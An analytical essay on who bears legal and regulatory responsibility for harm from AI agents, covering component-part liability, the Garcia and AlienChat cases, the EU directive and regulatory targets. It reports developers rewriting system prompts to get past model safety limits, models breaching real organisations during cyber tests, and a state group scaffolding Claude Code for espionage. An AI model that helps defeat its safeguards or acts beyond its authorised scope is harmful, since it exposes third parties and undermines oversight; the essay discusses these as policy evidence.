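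The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes summaries of US law called Restatements. They are not binding, but courts often adopt them. Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* makes the seller of a component liable for harm from the whole product in two situations:

- The component is defective in itself, and the defect causes the harm.
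- The seller substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

In *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al* (2001), the Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 5 and noted that every court to face the question had accepted a rule of this kind. Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, which reproduces a California jury instruction, quotes the California Supreme Court making the same point.

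The Tennessee case arose from an accident at a factory that made microwave ovens. Komatsu had supplied metal presses with a "light curtain", an infrared beam that stopped the machinery when anything crossed it. Another company, Orii, drew up the line's layout to the factory's specifications. The layout put a robot inside the area protected by the last press's beam, so the line could run only with that beam switched off. A worker reached into the press, a colleague restarted the line, and the worker lost much of one hand. A federal court ruled for Komatsu, partly because the presses were not unreasonably dangerous when they left Komatsu's factory.

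A model developer could make the same argument about refusal training or filters that a customer disabled to make an agent work. The injured person might reply that a safeguard is badly designed if customers predictably have to turn it off. That reply would be stronger if the developer knew that many customers were doing so.

The Restatement describes it as unjust and inefficient to make component sellers scrutinise products they had no role in developing, because they would need the expertise to review another company's decisions. This reasoning fits the maker of the scanner well, since it may not know that anyone has connected its product to a language model. It fits the largest model developers less well, because they already test their models in agents and may understand an agent's weaknesses better than the start-up that sells it.

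According to the Restatement's commentary, substantial participation can include designing a component specifically for one product, helping to change the product so that it accepts the component, or playing a large part in choosing the component. Building to a customer's specifications or giving technical advice isn't enough by itself. A model developer whose engineers help to design the start-up's agent would therefore be at greater risk of liability than one that only publishes documentation. That risk could discourage developers from helping customers make their agents safer, although the exception for advice reduces the problem.

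The rule also covers components that are safe separately but dangerous together. In the invented trial of a model and a specialist tool, each stayed within the regulator's limit alone, but the combination exceeded it. If neither component is defective, the company that combined them is responsible under section 5, unless a supplier took a substantial part in the design. A court does not have to calculate each component's share of the danger, and there is no single correct way to divide a joint result.

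The cases are less tidy than the rule. Fischer (2002), a law professor at the University of Missouri, observed that on the surface they "often appear confused and contradictory".

### Google and Character.AI

At least one American court has applied section 5 to a language model, though only at an early stage of a lawsuit. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had used the company's app, Character.AI, to talk with chatbots that played fictional characters. Garcia also sued the company's founders and Google, where they had developed a conversational model called LaMDA.

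In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused Google's request to dismiss the claim that it had made a component of Character Technologies' app. The judge distinguished supplying a component from publishing an idea. If Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had already made public, Google would not have supplied a component. But Garcia alleged that the model behind the app "was invented and initially built at Google", and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app.

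The judge relied on Google's cloud services when considering whether it had substantially participated. Garcia alleged that the app could not have existed without the specialised chips Google provided. The judge contrasted this with an earlier case, in which a court found that a company's work designing car seats with the car maker Saturn was not substantial participation. Garcia alleged that Character.AI was defective because of the model's humanlike manner, which she said had led her son to read too much meaning into its words.

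The reasoning on cloud services is open to question. Chips of this kind can run any model, and supplying them is different from helping to decide how a chatbot should behave. Supplying them looks closer to the technical services that the Restatement excludes when a supplier provides nothing else. If other courts followed the order on this point, a cloud provider could face claims over systems it had no part in designing. But the judge had to accept Garcia's allegations as true at this stage, so the order established only that the claim could continue.

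The judge also let Garcia pursue Google for aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia cited internal Google research on the dangers of LaMDA as evidence of knowledge. On substantial help, the judge distinguished Google's services from those in a Supreme Court case about Twitter, where a terrorist group had used a platform open to everyone, because Google had allegedly adapted its services to Character Technologies' needs. On this reasoning, a company that sells the same scanner to every customer faces little risk from such a claim, but it would face much more if it adapted the scanner for a customer it knew was breaking into networks.

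Google denied having created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it", according to ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*. No court decided whether that was true. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the judge dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). The agreement included Google and the two founders (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). A settlement is not an admission of liability. Other plaintiffs can cite the preliminary order, but the case produced no finding that a model's maker was liable for somebody else's app.

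### AlienChat and control over the output

In a criminal case in Shanghai, the court held the people who built the system responsible. AlienChat was a companion app that connected users to another company's language model outside China. In September 2025 the district court convicted its developer and its operator of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced them to four years and 18 months in prison, respectively.

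The court found that the defendants had written and changed the app's system prompts to get past the model's moral limits so it could keep producing obscene text. They also promoted the app with a chart of popular characters and rewards for the users who created them. The Hong Kong news service 經濟通 reports in *【ＡＩ】內地首宗AI陪聊App涉黃案二審未宣判* that the court considered the output highly controllable and predictable, and decided that the defendants had substantive control over it. Police had sampled 12,495 conversations from 150 paying users and classified 3,618 as obscene. These came from 141 of the users, which is hard to explain as an occasional fault in the model.

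The defence argued that the prompts were meant to make the characters livelier and more human, and that the text came from private exchanges between users and the AI. The district court agreed that private conversations were not dissemination in the usual sense, but still treated the defendants as producers of the text.

Both defendants appealed. Their lawyers reported that the appeal court adjourned the first hearing, in January 2026, partly to consider whether experts should explain the technology. IT之家's *国内首起 AI 开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判* reports that the court gave its final judgment on 3 December 2026, changing the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material and leaving both sentences unchanged. The prosecutors had originally charged the developer with dissemination alone, so lawyers and judges had disagreed throughout about what he had done, though the facts about the prompts changed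 little.

Sun and colleagues read the first judgment as faulting the system's developer rather than the underlying model, because the system's components had elicited the behaviour. That describes the reasoning fairly, but the model's maker was not on trial, so the judgment does not establish that a claim for compensation against the maker would have failed.

A later case from Yuyao, a city in Zhejiang province, addresses the model more directly. Six people had built a paid service that produced sexual text and images, using altered system prompts and other techniques to defeat a model's safety limits. *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 法治日报, quotes the judge as explaining that generative models usually contain safety filters and are not criminal tools in themselves. The defendants had turned a general tool into a criminal one. They pointed out that users had chosen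 the characters and typed the instructions, but the court answered that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built. The six received prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

China takes a similar approach to civil claims. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its first set of rules on AI disputes. Chang Tsi & Partners' *China’s First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026) explains that courts should divide responsibility among developers, providers and users based on factors such as each party's involvement, precautions and profit. Strict product liability applies only to AI in a physical form, such as a robot. A patient in China injured by a software agent would therefore normally have to prove fault, but one injured by a robot running the same model might not.

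In AlienChat, the Chinese courts convicted people who had deliberately removed a model's limits. Garcia alleged that the harmful feature was already in the model when the app was built around it, and that the model's original maker had helped with the integration. The two cases are compatible, because a court that accepted both accounts could reasonably blame the builder in AlienChat and both the builder and the supplier in Garcia.

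### The European directive

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 on defective products covers components and software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while earlier products stay under rules dating from 1985. Member states must adopt the directive into national law by the same date. Injured people sue under national law, so if a country adopts the directive late, its residents must rely on the older rules until it does.

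The directive treats software as a product, whether customers download it or use it over the internet. According to its preamble, the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A component can be intangible and need only be interconnected with a product, so a model that an agent calls on a remote server can qualify. The manufacturer of a defective component is liable, along with the product's manufacturer, if the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer had control over integrating the component. But the component's manufacturer has a defence if the product's defect is attributable to the product's design or to instructions from the company that designed it.

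"Control" includes authorising or consenting to someone else's addition. But according to the preamble, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible or failing to forbid it. Many agents let customers connect almost any tool. If the hospital connected a tool that the start-up had never approved, the start-up could argue that the addition was outside its control.

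Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then markets it or puts it into service, becomes its manufacturer for liability purposes. If product-safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. Adding a tool without retraining the model could meet this test, but could not meet the European Commission's compute criterion for modified models. The modifier has a defence if the defect is in a part of the product that the modification did not affect.

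The two approaches would probably divide responsibility for the patient's injury as follows, assuming that an American court accepted the software as a product.

| Cause of the injury | US component rule | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignores a clear instruction not to restart machines | Start-up, and the model's developer if this is a defect in the model | Same, with both liable for the full amount |
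| The start-up never restricted what the agent could restart | Start-up, and the model's developer only if it took a substantial part in the design | Start-up, since the model's developer can blame the agent's design |
| The scanner wrongly labels the monitor as an office computer | Start-up and the scanner's maker | Same, with both liable for the full amount |
| The hospital connects an unapproved tool, which causes the restart | Mainly the hospital, and the tool's maker if the tool is defective | Same, and the hospital might count as the manufacturer of the modified agent |

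The directive also helps claimants with evidence. A court can order a company to disclose what it knows. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, as long as the claimant has shown that this is likely.

But the directive compensates only individuals. It covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. A hospital whose network went down because of a defective agent could not use it to recover its own losses. The main victims of many cyberattacks are organisations, which would have to rely on contracts or national negligence law.

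Deliberate misuse also makes liability harder to establish in both Europe and the United States, because an agent that attacks somebody else's network at its user's request is not necessarily defective. The victim would have to argue that a reasonably safe agent would have refused. In an American negligence case, the developer could also argue that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation, though courts are less receptive to this if the developer should have expected that very crime.

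### When developers blame the test environment

Developers have already had to explain harm for which the model was only one possible cause. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, which it said had been misconfigured (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Meta in August and Google in September also attributed testing incidents to a misconfigured environment or a testing partner.

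An explanation like this can be accurate without settling who is responsible. A company that configures its own test is responsible for the environment as well as the model, so blaming the environment changes what engineers should repair but not who should pay. If a partner configured the test, the partner is in much the same position as the start-up that built the hospital's agent. The developer could say that it supplied a sound component, and the partner could reply that the developer took a substantial part in the design by commissioning the test and choosing the tools.

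A missing barrier also doesn't explain why a model took the action it would have blocked. Two models can behave very differently in the same environment, as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did when OpenAI planted tempting targets around their tasks, so both the environment and the model may be at fault. To separate their effects, investigators could rerun the test with the original model in a corrected environment and with a different model in the faulty one. The developer usually holds the logs and weights required for these reruns, and it has an interest in the result.

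### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Knowing what caused an accident does not settle who should pay for it. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply, since that party then has a reason to prevent the next one. For AI systems, which party that is can depend on how many products use the same model.

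Suppose an agent built on a model causes $100,000 of expected harm, meaning the average loss weighted by probability. The downstream developer can halve this for $10,000 by narrowing the agent's permissions. The model's developer can also halve it by retraining the model for $80,000, and the retraining covers every system that uses the model.

| | Cost of precautions | Remaining expected harm | Total cost |
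|---|---|---|---|
| **One system** | | | |
| Nobody acts | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Downstream developer acts | $10,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Model developer acts | $80,000 | $50,000 | $130,000 |
| **A hundred systems** | | | |
| Nobody acts | $0 | $10,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Downstream developers act | $1,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $6,000,000 |
| Model developer acts | $80,000 | $5,000,000 | $5,080,000 |

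If only one system uses the model, the downstream developer should act, and retraining the model would cost more than the harm it prevented. With a hundred systems, retraining the model once for $80,000 replaces a hundred separate fixes costing $1 million in total. The two approaches cost the same at eight systems, and beyond that the model's developer can prevent the harm at lower cost. A general-purpose model may support thousands of systems, so this reasoning often supports placing liability on its developer.

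Several assumptions behind this result may be wrong. Retraining might make the model less useful for legitimate work. If it reduced the value of each of the hundred systems by more than $9,200, the model developer's fix would cost more than the downstream fixes. This could well happen in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often need the same abilities.

The example also assumes that only one of them needs to act. Suppose instead that the two precautions work independently, each halving the harm the other leaves. After the model's developer has acted, each system still has $50,000 of expected harm, and a downstream developer can remove $25,000 of it for $10,000. Everyone should then take precautions, which lowers the total cost to $3.58 million, with $1.08 million spent on precautions and $2.5 million in remaining harm. A rule that made only the cheapest avoider liable would miss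 this saving because the others would have no reason to act.

Contracts could in principle correct a poor choice of liability rule. If the law made only the hundred downstream developers liable, they could each pay the model's developer $800 to retrain the model, much less than the $10,000 each would spend alone. In practice, they may not know about one another or about the fix, and each might wait for the others to pay. A developer that sells access to its model can solve part of this problem by retraining the model and raising its price, but one that publishes its weights for free can't recover the cost that way.

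Liability also has little effect on a company that couldn't pay the damages. Suppose the $100,000 of expected harm is a 1% chance of a $10 million accident, and the start-up has $500,000 in assets. It can lose at most $500,000, so its expected payment is $5,000. The $10,000 precaution would halve the risk but save the start-up only $2,500. The start-up is still the cheapest avoider for a single system, but the threat of a lawsuit doesn't give it enough reason to act. Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer would charge less for a safer agent. Making a richer company share the liability could also help.

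### Joint liability and open release

Under joint and several liability, an injured person can recover the full amount from any company that is liable, and that company can then seek contributions from the others. The EU directive requires this when more than one company is liable for the same damage. Many American states have limited it, for example by requiring each defendant to pay only for its own share of the fault.

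The strongest reason for joint liability is that the companies are better able than the victim to work out what happened. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how knowledge is spread along the supply chain. A model's developer knows its limitations but not how customers will use it. The companies that adapt the model are often smaller and less technically capable, although they choose the setting where harm occurs. Users understand their own work but may not know about weaknesses that others have found. Some risks arise only from how the parts interact, so they may not appear until the system is in use. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem".

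If each defendant paid only its own share, the patient would have to prove those shares with evidence the defendants hold, and would lose whatever an insolvent start-up owed. Joint liability shifts both problems to the companies. They can prepare by agreeing in advance who will pay for which failures, and a model's developer has a reason to check that its customers are careful and insured.

The objection is that it can make a company pay for things the company could not have known about or controlled. Reed and colleagues, whose work Microsoft helped to fund, make a version of this objection when discussing regulation. They argue that the organisation using the AI should remain primarily responsible, but that the law should also recognise each supplier's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. They draw on Fraser and Suzor, who argue that it is coherent to hold a party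 accountable only if it has knowledge and control at the same time. They also cite Selbst's argument that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. If Selbst is right, a negligence claim could fail against every company in the chain, even though the patient's injury was a predictable result of selling such agents in large numbers. That is an argument for strict liability, which does not depend on foreseeing a particular error.

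Legal scholars have not settled on an answer. Gardhouse and colleagues list recent articles, including Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Kannegieter's *Nondeterministic Torts* (2026) and Abraham and Sharkey's forthcoming *Untangling AI Liability*. Another forthcoming article, *How to Count AIs* by Arbel and colleagues, is about how to determine what counts as a single agent when assigning liability. Deciding whether a model and its tools count as one thing or several is an early step in nearly all the cases above.

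Joint liability is hardest to defend for developers who publish their weights. Suppose the hundred systems in the example use a free, downloadable model whose developer has already made the $80,000 fix, leaving $5 million in expected harm. A developer that sold access could cover this by charging each customer $50,000, and could refuse customers who seemed careless. The open developer has no such income and may not know who its users are. If the downstream companies cannot pay, the developer could be liable for most of the harm while receiving none of the benefit, so it may decide not to publish a model that would do far more good than harm. Open developers raised a similar concern about California's SB 1047.

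If the open developer is exempt from liability and the start-up that used its model is insolvent, the injured patient bears the loss. Publication is also irreversible, which is a reason to expect more care before release. But the component rule already gives open developers considerable protection, since a developer that has no contact with the companies using its model can hardly have taken a substantial part in designing their products. The EU directive goes further and excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into its own commercial product remains liable for that product. A large company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services might not qualify for the exclusion.

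A compromise would be to hold developers of open-weight models liable for carelessness before release but not for every later defect in a product built on those models. A court could ask whether the developer tested the model with tools already available, such as a public attack toolkit, and whether it ignored a serious danger the tests revealed. The court would not expect the developer to have anticipated a toolkit that appeared a year later.

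The cheapest-avoider argument is also weaker for open models than the example suggests. The $80,000 fix covers a hundred systems only if all of them keep it, and the people most likely to cause harm deliberately are also the most likely to retrain the model to remove it. The fix would still help careful companies avoid accidents. But it might prevent far less than half the harm from attackers, and a downstream developer or tool maker that still controls its own product could then be the cheaper avoider.

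## Which actors does each choice of regulatory target reach?

A court can order compensation only after someone has suffered harm, and a start-up with few assets may have little to fear from a lawsuit. Governments therefore also impose duties in advance, through laws that can target models, systems, companies, cloud providers or uses. The choice of target determines who has to act and who can contribute to a dangerous system without having any duties.

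### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that whether a use is harmful depends mostly on its context, which a model usually has no access to. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks somebody into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harmful part is the web page or attachment, which the attacker never has to show the model. Only a model that refused to write emails would be certain not to help with phishing.

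The same problem arises with disinformation. An attacker can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context separately. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly sit outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

They allow a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They originally listed sexual images made without consent too, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. Many developers refuse all requests for nude images anyway, because this does them much less harm than refusing all requests to write emails would. It can therefore still make sense to build a precaution into a model that lacks context, if refusing too much does little harm.

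The essay shows that a model often can't distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one. Its case against all rules on models is much weaker, because some precautions don't depend on the model's judgment. For example, a developer can keep the weights secret or sell access only to customers it has checked. OpenAI's plan to give defenders more of Astra's cyber abilities relies on knowing who the customer is, which is harder to fake than an assurance in a prompt.

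Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, accepts many of the essay's points but rejects the general rule. He argues that some precautions make most sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or the setting where people use it, so choosing between them takes judgement. This seems right, and it shifts the question from where safety is located to the more practical one of who can take which precautions. For instance, a tendency to deceive may develop in training and then appear in every product built on the model. Customers could do little about it, and most would not know it was there.

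The disagreement partly reflects two traditions of safety work, which *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares. Safety engineers normally assess a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Frontier model researchers typically ask questions that go beyond any one application, such as whether a model could evade human control. An agent that runs part of a hospital's network would need both kinds of assessment, and different organisations might have to carry them out.

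### Gains from outside the model

Rules on models were attractive partly because they were easy to administer. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that when most progress came from larger training runs, regulators could track chips and energy and roughly predict the next model's capabilities.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such rules become less effective as more capability comes from outside the model. They divide these improvements into three kinds:

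- **Inference gain** comes from using more computation when the model runs. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
- **Systems gain** comes from tools, scaffolds, elaborate prompts and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Google's Big Sleep combined a model with a code browser and a debugger, and Goemans and colleagues describe it as the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day flaw.
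- **Asset gain** comes from something that the model's developer and testers don't have, such as classified data, undisclosed software flaws or specialised hardware.

These categories partly match the distinction between elicited and supplied capability. Extra inference mostly elicits what a model can already do, a restricted asset mostly supplies something new, and systems gain can come from either. This affects what a developer can find out before release. The developer can test for inference gain by spending more on inference, and it can try many scaffolds, though somebody may later build a better one. But it can't measure what its model would do with a secret database it has never seen. Fortunately, few people hold such assets, and many of the examples belong to governments.

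Goemans and colleagues want to supplement rules on models, not replace them. They consider the objection that a model's own ability still limits what any scaffold can achieve, since many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. They reply that more people can do dangerous things as widely available models improve, even if the most capable systems still need the best models. Both points fit the cyber evidence. Small models did well with Incalmo's ready-made procedures, but building exploits still depended heavily on the model.

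Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if other companies took on some of the duties that now fall on model developers. But under the paper's proposals, developers would also take on more work. They would keep testing models after release, watch public code and leaderboards for better scaffolds, and try to forecast how much more capability others might bring out.

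### Five cases and five targets

The table shows whom each kind of rule would reach in five cases. For this comparison, a rule on models applies to whoever trained the model, and a rule on systems applies to whoever supplies or runs a complete system. A rule on companies applies only to firms that spend heavily on developing frontier models. A rule on cloud providers applies to firms that rent out computers, and a rule on uses applies to the person who gives the system its task.

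Each cell names the party with the duty and estimates how well that party can see the danger and reduce it.

| Case | Model | System | Company | Cloud provider | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory sells its own agent | Laboratory. Sees: yes. Reduces: yes. | Laboratory. Sees: yes. Reduces: yes. | Laboratory's host. Sees: little. Reduces: by ending service. | Customer. Sees: its own use. Reduces: partly. |
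| A start-up adds specialist tools to a rented model | Model's developer. Sees: requests, not the whole product. Reduces: partly. | Start-up. Sees: tools and customers, not the model's hidden flaws. Reduces: largely. | Model's developer, not the start-up. Sees: partly. Reduces: partly. | Hosts of the model and product. See: little. Reduce: by ending service. | Customer. Sees: its own use. Reduces: partly. |
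| Volunteers publish a scaffold without a model | Developers of models that people attach. See: only on their own servers. Reduce: only there. | Nobody until someone attaches a model, then that person. Sees: yes. Reduces: if willing. | Large developers of models that people attach. See: only on their own servers. Reduce: only there. | Hosts of people who run it on rented computers. See: little. Reduce: by ending service. | People who run it. See: their own use. Reduce: if willing. |
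| A user runs open weights with private tools | Developer of the weights. Sees: no. Reduces: only before release. | User, if the law covers private systems. Sees: yes. Reduces: if willing. | Developer of the weights, if large. Sees: no. Reduces: only before release. | User's host, if there is one. Sees: little. Reduces: by ending service. | User. Sees: yes. Reduces: if willing. |
| A firm makes specialist software that agents call | Model's developer, not the software maker. Sees: calls through its own servers. Reduces: partly. | Builder of each agent, not the software maker. Sees: partly. Reduces: by disconnecting the software. | Large model developers, not the software maker. See: partly. Reduce: partly. | Software's host, if it runs online. Sees: little. Reduces: by ending service. | User of the agent, not the software maker. Sees: partly. Reduces: partly. |

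The choice of target matters least when a laboratory sells its own agent. Rules on models, systems and companies would all reach the same firm, and that firm can inspect every part of the product.

In the start-up example, rules on models and rules on systems reach different firms, and each firm has knowledge or access that the other lacks. The start-up knows what its tools do and who its customers are. The model's developer can test the model without its safeguards and read the requests sent to its servers, but it may not know how the answers are used. Reed and colleagues describe this split in knowledge.

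Volunteers who publish a scaffold are hard to classify because a scaffold isn't a system until somebody runs a model in it. They also can't recall copies once they've published it. A large developer can still reach anyone who runs the scaffold with a model on its servers, but not someone who runs it with downloaded weights.

Rules on uses reach somebody in every row, but that person is often a poor target. A careful customer is unlikely to notice a flaw that developed in training, and a criminal already intends to break the law. Rules on uses can also cover much harmless activity. Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that required impact assessments when AI made decisions affecting jobs and important services. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that a small business advertising a job on social media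 might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement.

### Rules on the largest companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would decide which companies to regulate based on characteristics of the companies themselves. For example, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced AI. They expect such a rule to need fewer updates than a training-compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. They count five to ten US firms that develop frontier systems.

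A regulator can see some dangers only by looking at everything a company has. Suppose a developer has a highly capable agent without secret information about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has such information. Each may be fairly safe alone, but the agent could become much more dangerous if it could call the weaker model as a tool. Tests of one model at a time would miss this, and so might a training-compute threshold that only one of the models exceeds. The company is well placed to check the combination because it has both models. Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention risks that don't come from a model's properties, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm or sabotage by an employee.

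A company-based trigger also improves the incentives for testing. If duties began only when a developer discovered a dangerous capability, the developer would have a reason not to look for one. Under the spending rule, its duties would apply whatever it found. But the rule doesn't remove every reason to test badly. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a developer has little to gain from building the best possible attack system around its own model, because it may find a capability that it can't remove. They propose that outside organisations lead such tests.

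Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be. One modest version would require companies to disclose at regular intervals whether they had found major new capabilities in any model or system, and to also disclose before a big change. Nobody would then have to decide when a new scaffold or a round of fine-tuning creates a "new" model. This would help with products such as OpenAI's always-on agents, which run on a model the company had already released.

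The proposal depends on models more than its name suggests. The sample wording counts only spending on work intended "to develop or train" advanced models towards the $1 billion. A software company that built only on rented models would be exempt, as under California's law, even if it spent $2 billion on scaffolds and attack tools. Legislators could cover very large agent builders by counting that spending too, but the start-up in the table would still be far too small to reach the threshold.

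Companies might also try to divide their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways of treating related firms as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few companies. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous capability could spread to many models behind the frontier. They think rules on the largest companies would still be necessary in that case but might not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

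A proposed industry self-regulatory organisation has the same limit. According to Lawfare, the US executive branch was considering the idea, and the organisation's rules would bind every frontier developer with the force of law. Companies could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Such a body might write better technical rules than a legislature could, but it would have authority over the volunteers or the software maker only if membership were defined much more broadly.

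### Are there too many builders to supervise?

Rules on systems would reach the start-up directly. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) discusses firms and people who modify someone else's model, by retraining it or putting a scaffold around it. Possible duties include registering, testing the modified model, adding safeguards and reporting incidents.

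The strongest objection to regulating systems is the number of organisations that build them. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosted more than 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote, and many appeared to be modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Compliance costs would fall hardest on small firms, and a regulator would have to spread its few experts over a huge number of products, most of which would pose little danger. Goemans and colleagues list language-learning apps, legal assistants and customer service agents among the systems that usually don't extend what a frontier model can do.

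The same figures also support placing duties on model developers. Those 18,000 organisations all used models from one developer through one cloud service, so a change to the models or the service could affect all of them at once. Williams and colleagues expect some duties of this kind to be necessary. A developer could monitor customers' fine-tuning, vet customers before giving them more freedom to modify its model, and leave a safety margin for the changes it expects them to make. These measures are much less effective once the weights are public. The duties could also make developers so cautious that they forbid useful modifications.

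To limit how many organisations need supervising, Goemans and colleagues focus on systems significantly more capable than the models inside them. A coding assistant that only presents a model's answers more neatly would have no new duties, while an agent that makes a mediocre model good at hacking might. If 1% of the 18,000 organisations built something like that, the regulator would have a manageable 180 to supervise. It would still have to find them, which Goemans and colleagues acknowledge is difficult. A public catalogue could help. Gardhouse and colleagues cite one, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, in which Staufer and colleagues document the technical and safety features of agents already in use.

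However, the size of the improvement isn't a good test by itself. Suppose experts consider any system dangerous if it scores 50 or more on a hacking test.

| Product | Model with a standard scaffold | Complete system | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 40 | 35 |
| B | 46 | 52 | 6 |
| C | 60 | 62 | 2 |

A rule that covered improvements of more than 20 points would apply to A, which isn't dangerous, and would miss B, which is. It makes more sense to cover systems that pass a danger threshold their models did not pass, which here means only B. C is also dangerous, but so was its model, and the model's developer should already be dealing with that.

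The improvement a tool provides also shrinks as models get better. If a newer model with only a shell could do most of what Sonnet 4 needed Incalmo to do, the measured improvement from Incalmo would be small, but the system would be no less dangerous. A builder could therefore switch to a stronger model to escape a rule based on improvement.

### Who would measure the improvement?

Someone would have to test both the model and the complete system, and no one is well placed to do this alone. The start-up has the complete system but rents the model with its safeguards on, so it can't easily measure what its product could do if those safeguards failed. Realistic attack tests might also get its account suspended, and it has a commercial interest in finding little dangerous capability. The model's developer can turn off the safeguards but doesn't have the start-up's tools, and it could hardly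 test thousands of customers' products. An independent laboratory or government institute would need cooperation from both companies.

Williams and colleagues suggest a criterion that could make much of this testing unnecessary. A developer would write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. A customer would then have few or no extra duties unless its changes broke one of the safety case's assumptions.

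For example, a developer might show that its model is acceptable with a browser, a code interpreter and ordinary debugging tools. A firm that builds a legal assistant would be well within those limits. A start-up that connects a specialist toolkit for moving through networks would exceed them and would have to test the combination or ask the developer to do so. A builder's duties would then depend on what it added, and most builders would only need to check their tools against a list.

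A criterion like this handles tools much better than one based on the compute used for a modification, because connecting a tool may use no compute. Its weakness is that the developer chooses the assumptions, and could assume as little as possible and leave most customers outside the safety case. That would shift work to firms that know less about the model. A regulator could counter this by requiring developers to cover the tools their customers commonly use.

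Even a well-designed rule would mainly help with builders who are careless or uninformed. In March 2025, Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a downstream developer had caused concrete harm, though they thought this might be because harm is hard to trace to a modification. Goemans and colleagues cite a clearer example from later that year, when a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code for cyber espionage. Such a group would not register or file a test report. Anthropic could act because it ran the model, so a duty on the model developer to monitor use would have been more relevant than any duty on the builder.

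Williams and colleagues therefore propose starting with voluntary guidance and duties on model developers, then adding targeted duties for downstream developers if they can still raise risks to an unacceptable level. This order makes sense as long as the most dangerous systems use models that run on the model developers' servers. It is less convincing if downloadable models can do the same work, because model developers then lack the ongoing control that could make duties on downstream developers unnecessary.

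### Systems that change after assessment

Gardhouse and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which applies to rules on both models and systems. They argue that the EU's AI Act treats AI as a fixed artefact with clear boundaries, one that can be assessed before release and whose risks stay fairly stable afterwards. But an agent chooses its own steps, uses outside tools and adapts to what it finds, so a pre-release assessment may be a poor guide to how it will behave in a new setting.

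They illustrate the problem with Anthropic's experiments in which Claude ran an office vending machine. In the original trial, Claude lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version used better models and added a second agent as "CEO". It did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

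The contrast between the two offices is good evidence that results from one workplace may not carry over to another, even when nobody has changed the system. It is weaker evidence about dangerous capability, because it concerns poor judgement and how easily people could exploit that. People in the two offices may also have differed in how hard they tried to trick the system. A rule on fixed artefacts could still be adequate for some dangers, because a set of weights that can build browser exploits will probably still be able to do so next year, in any office.

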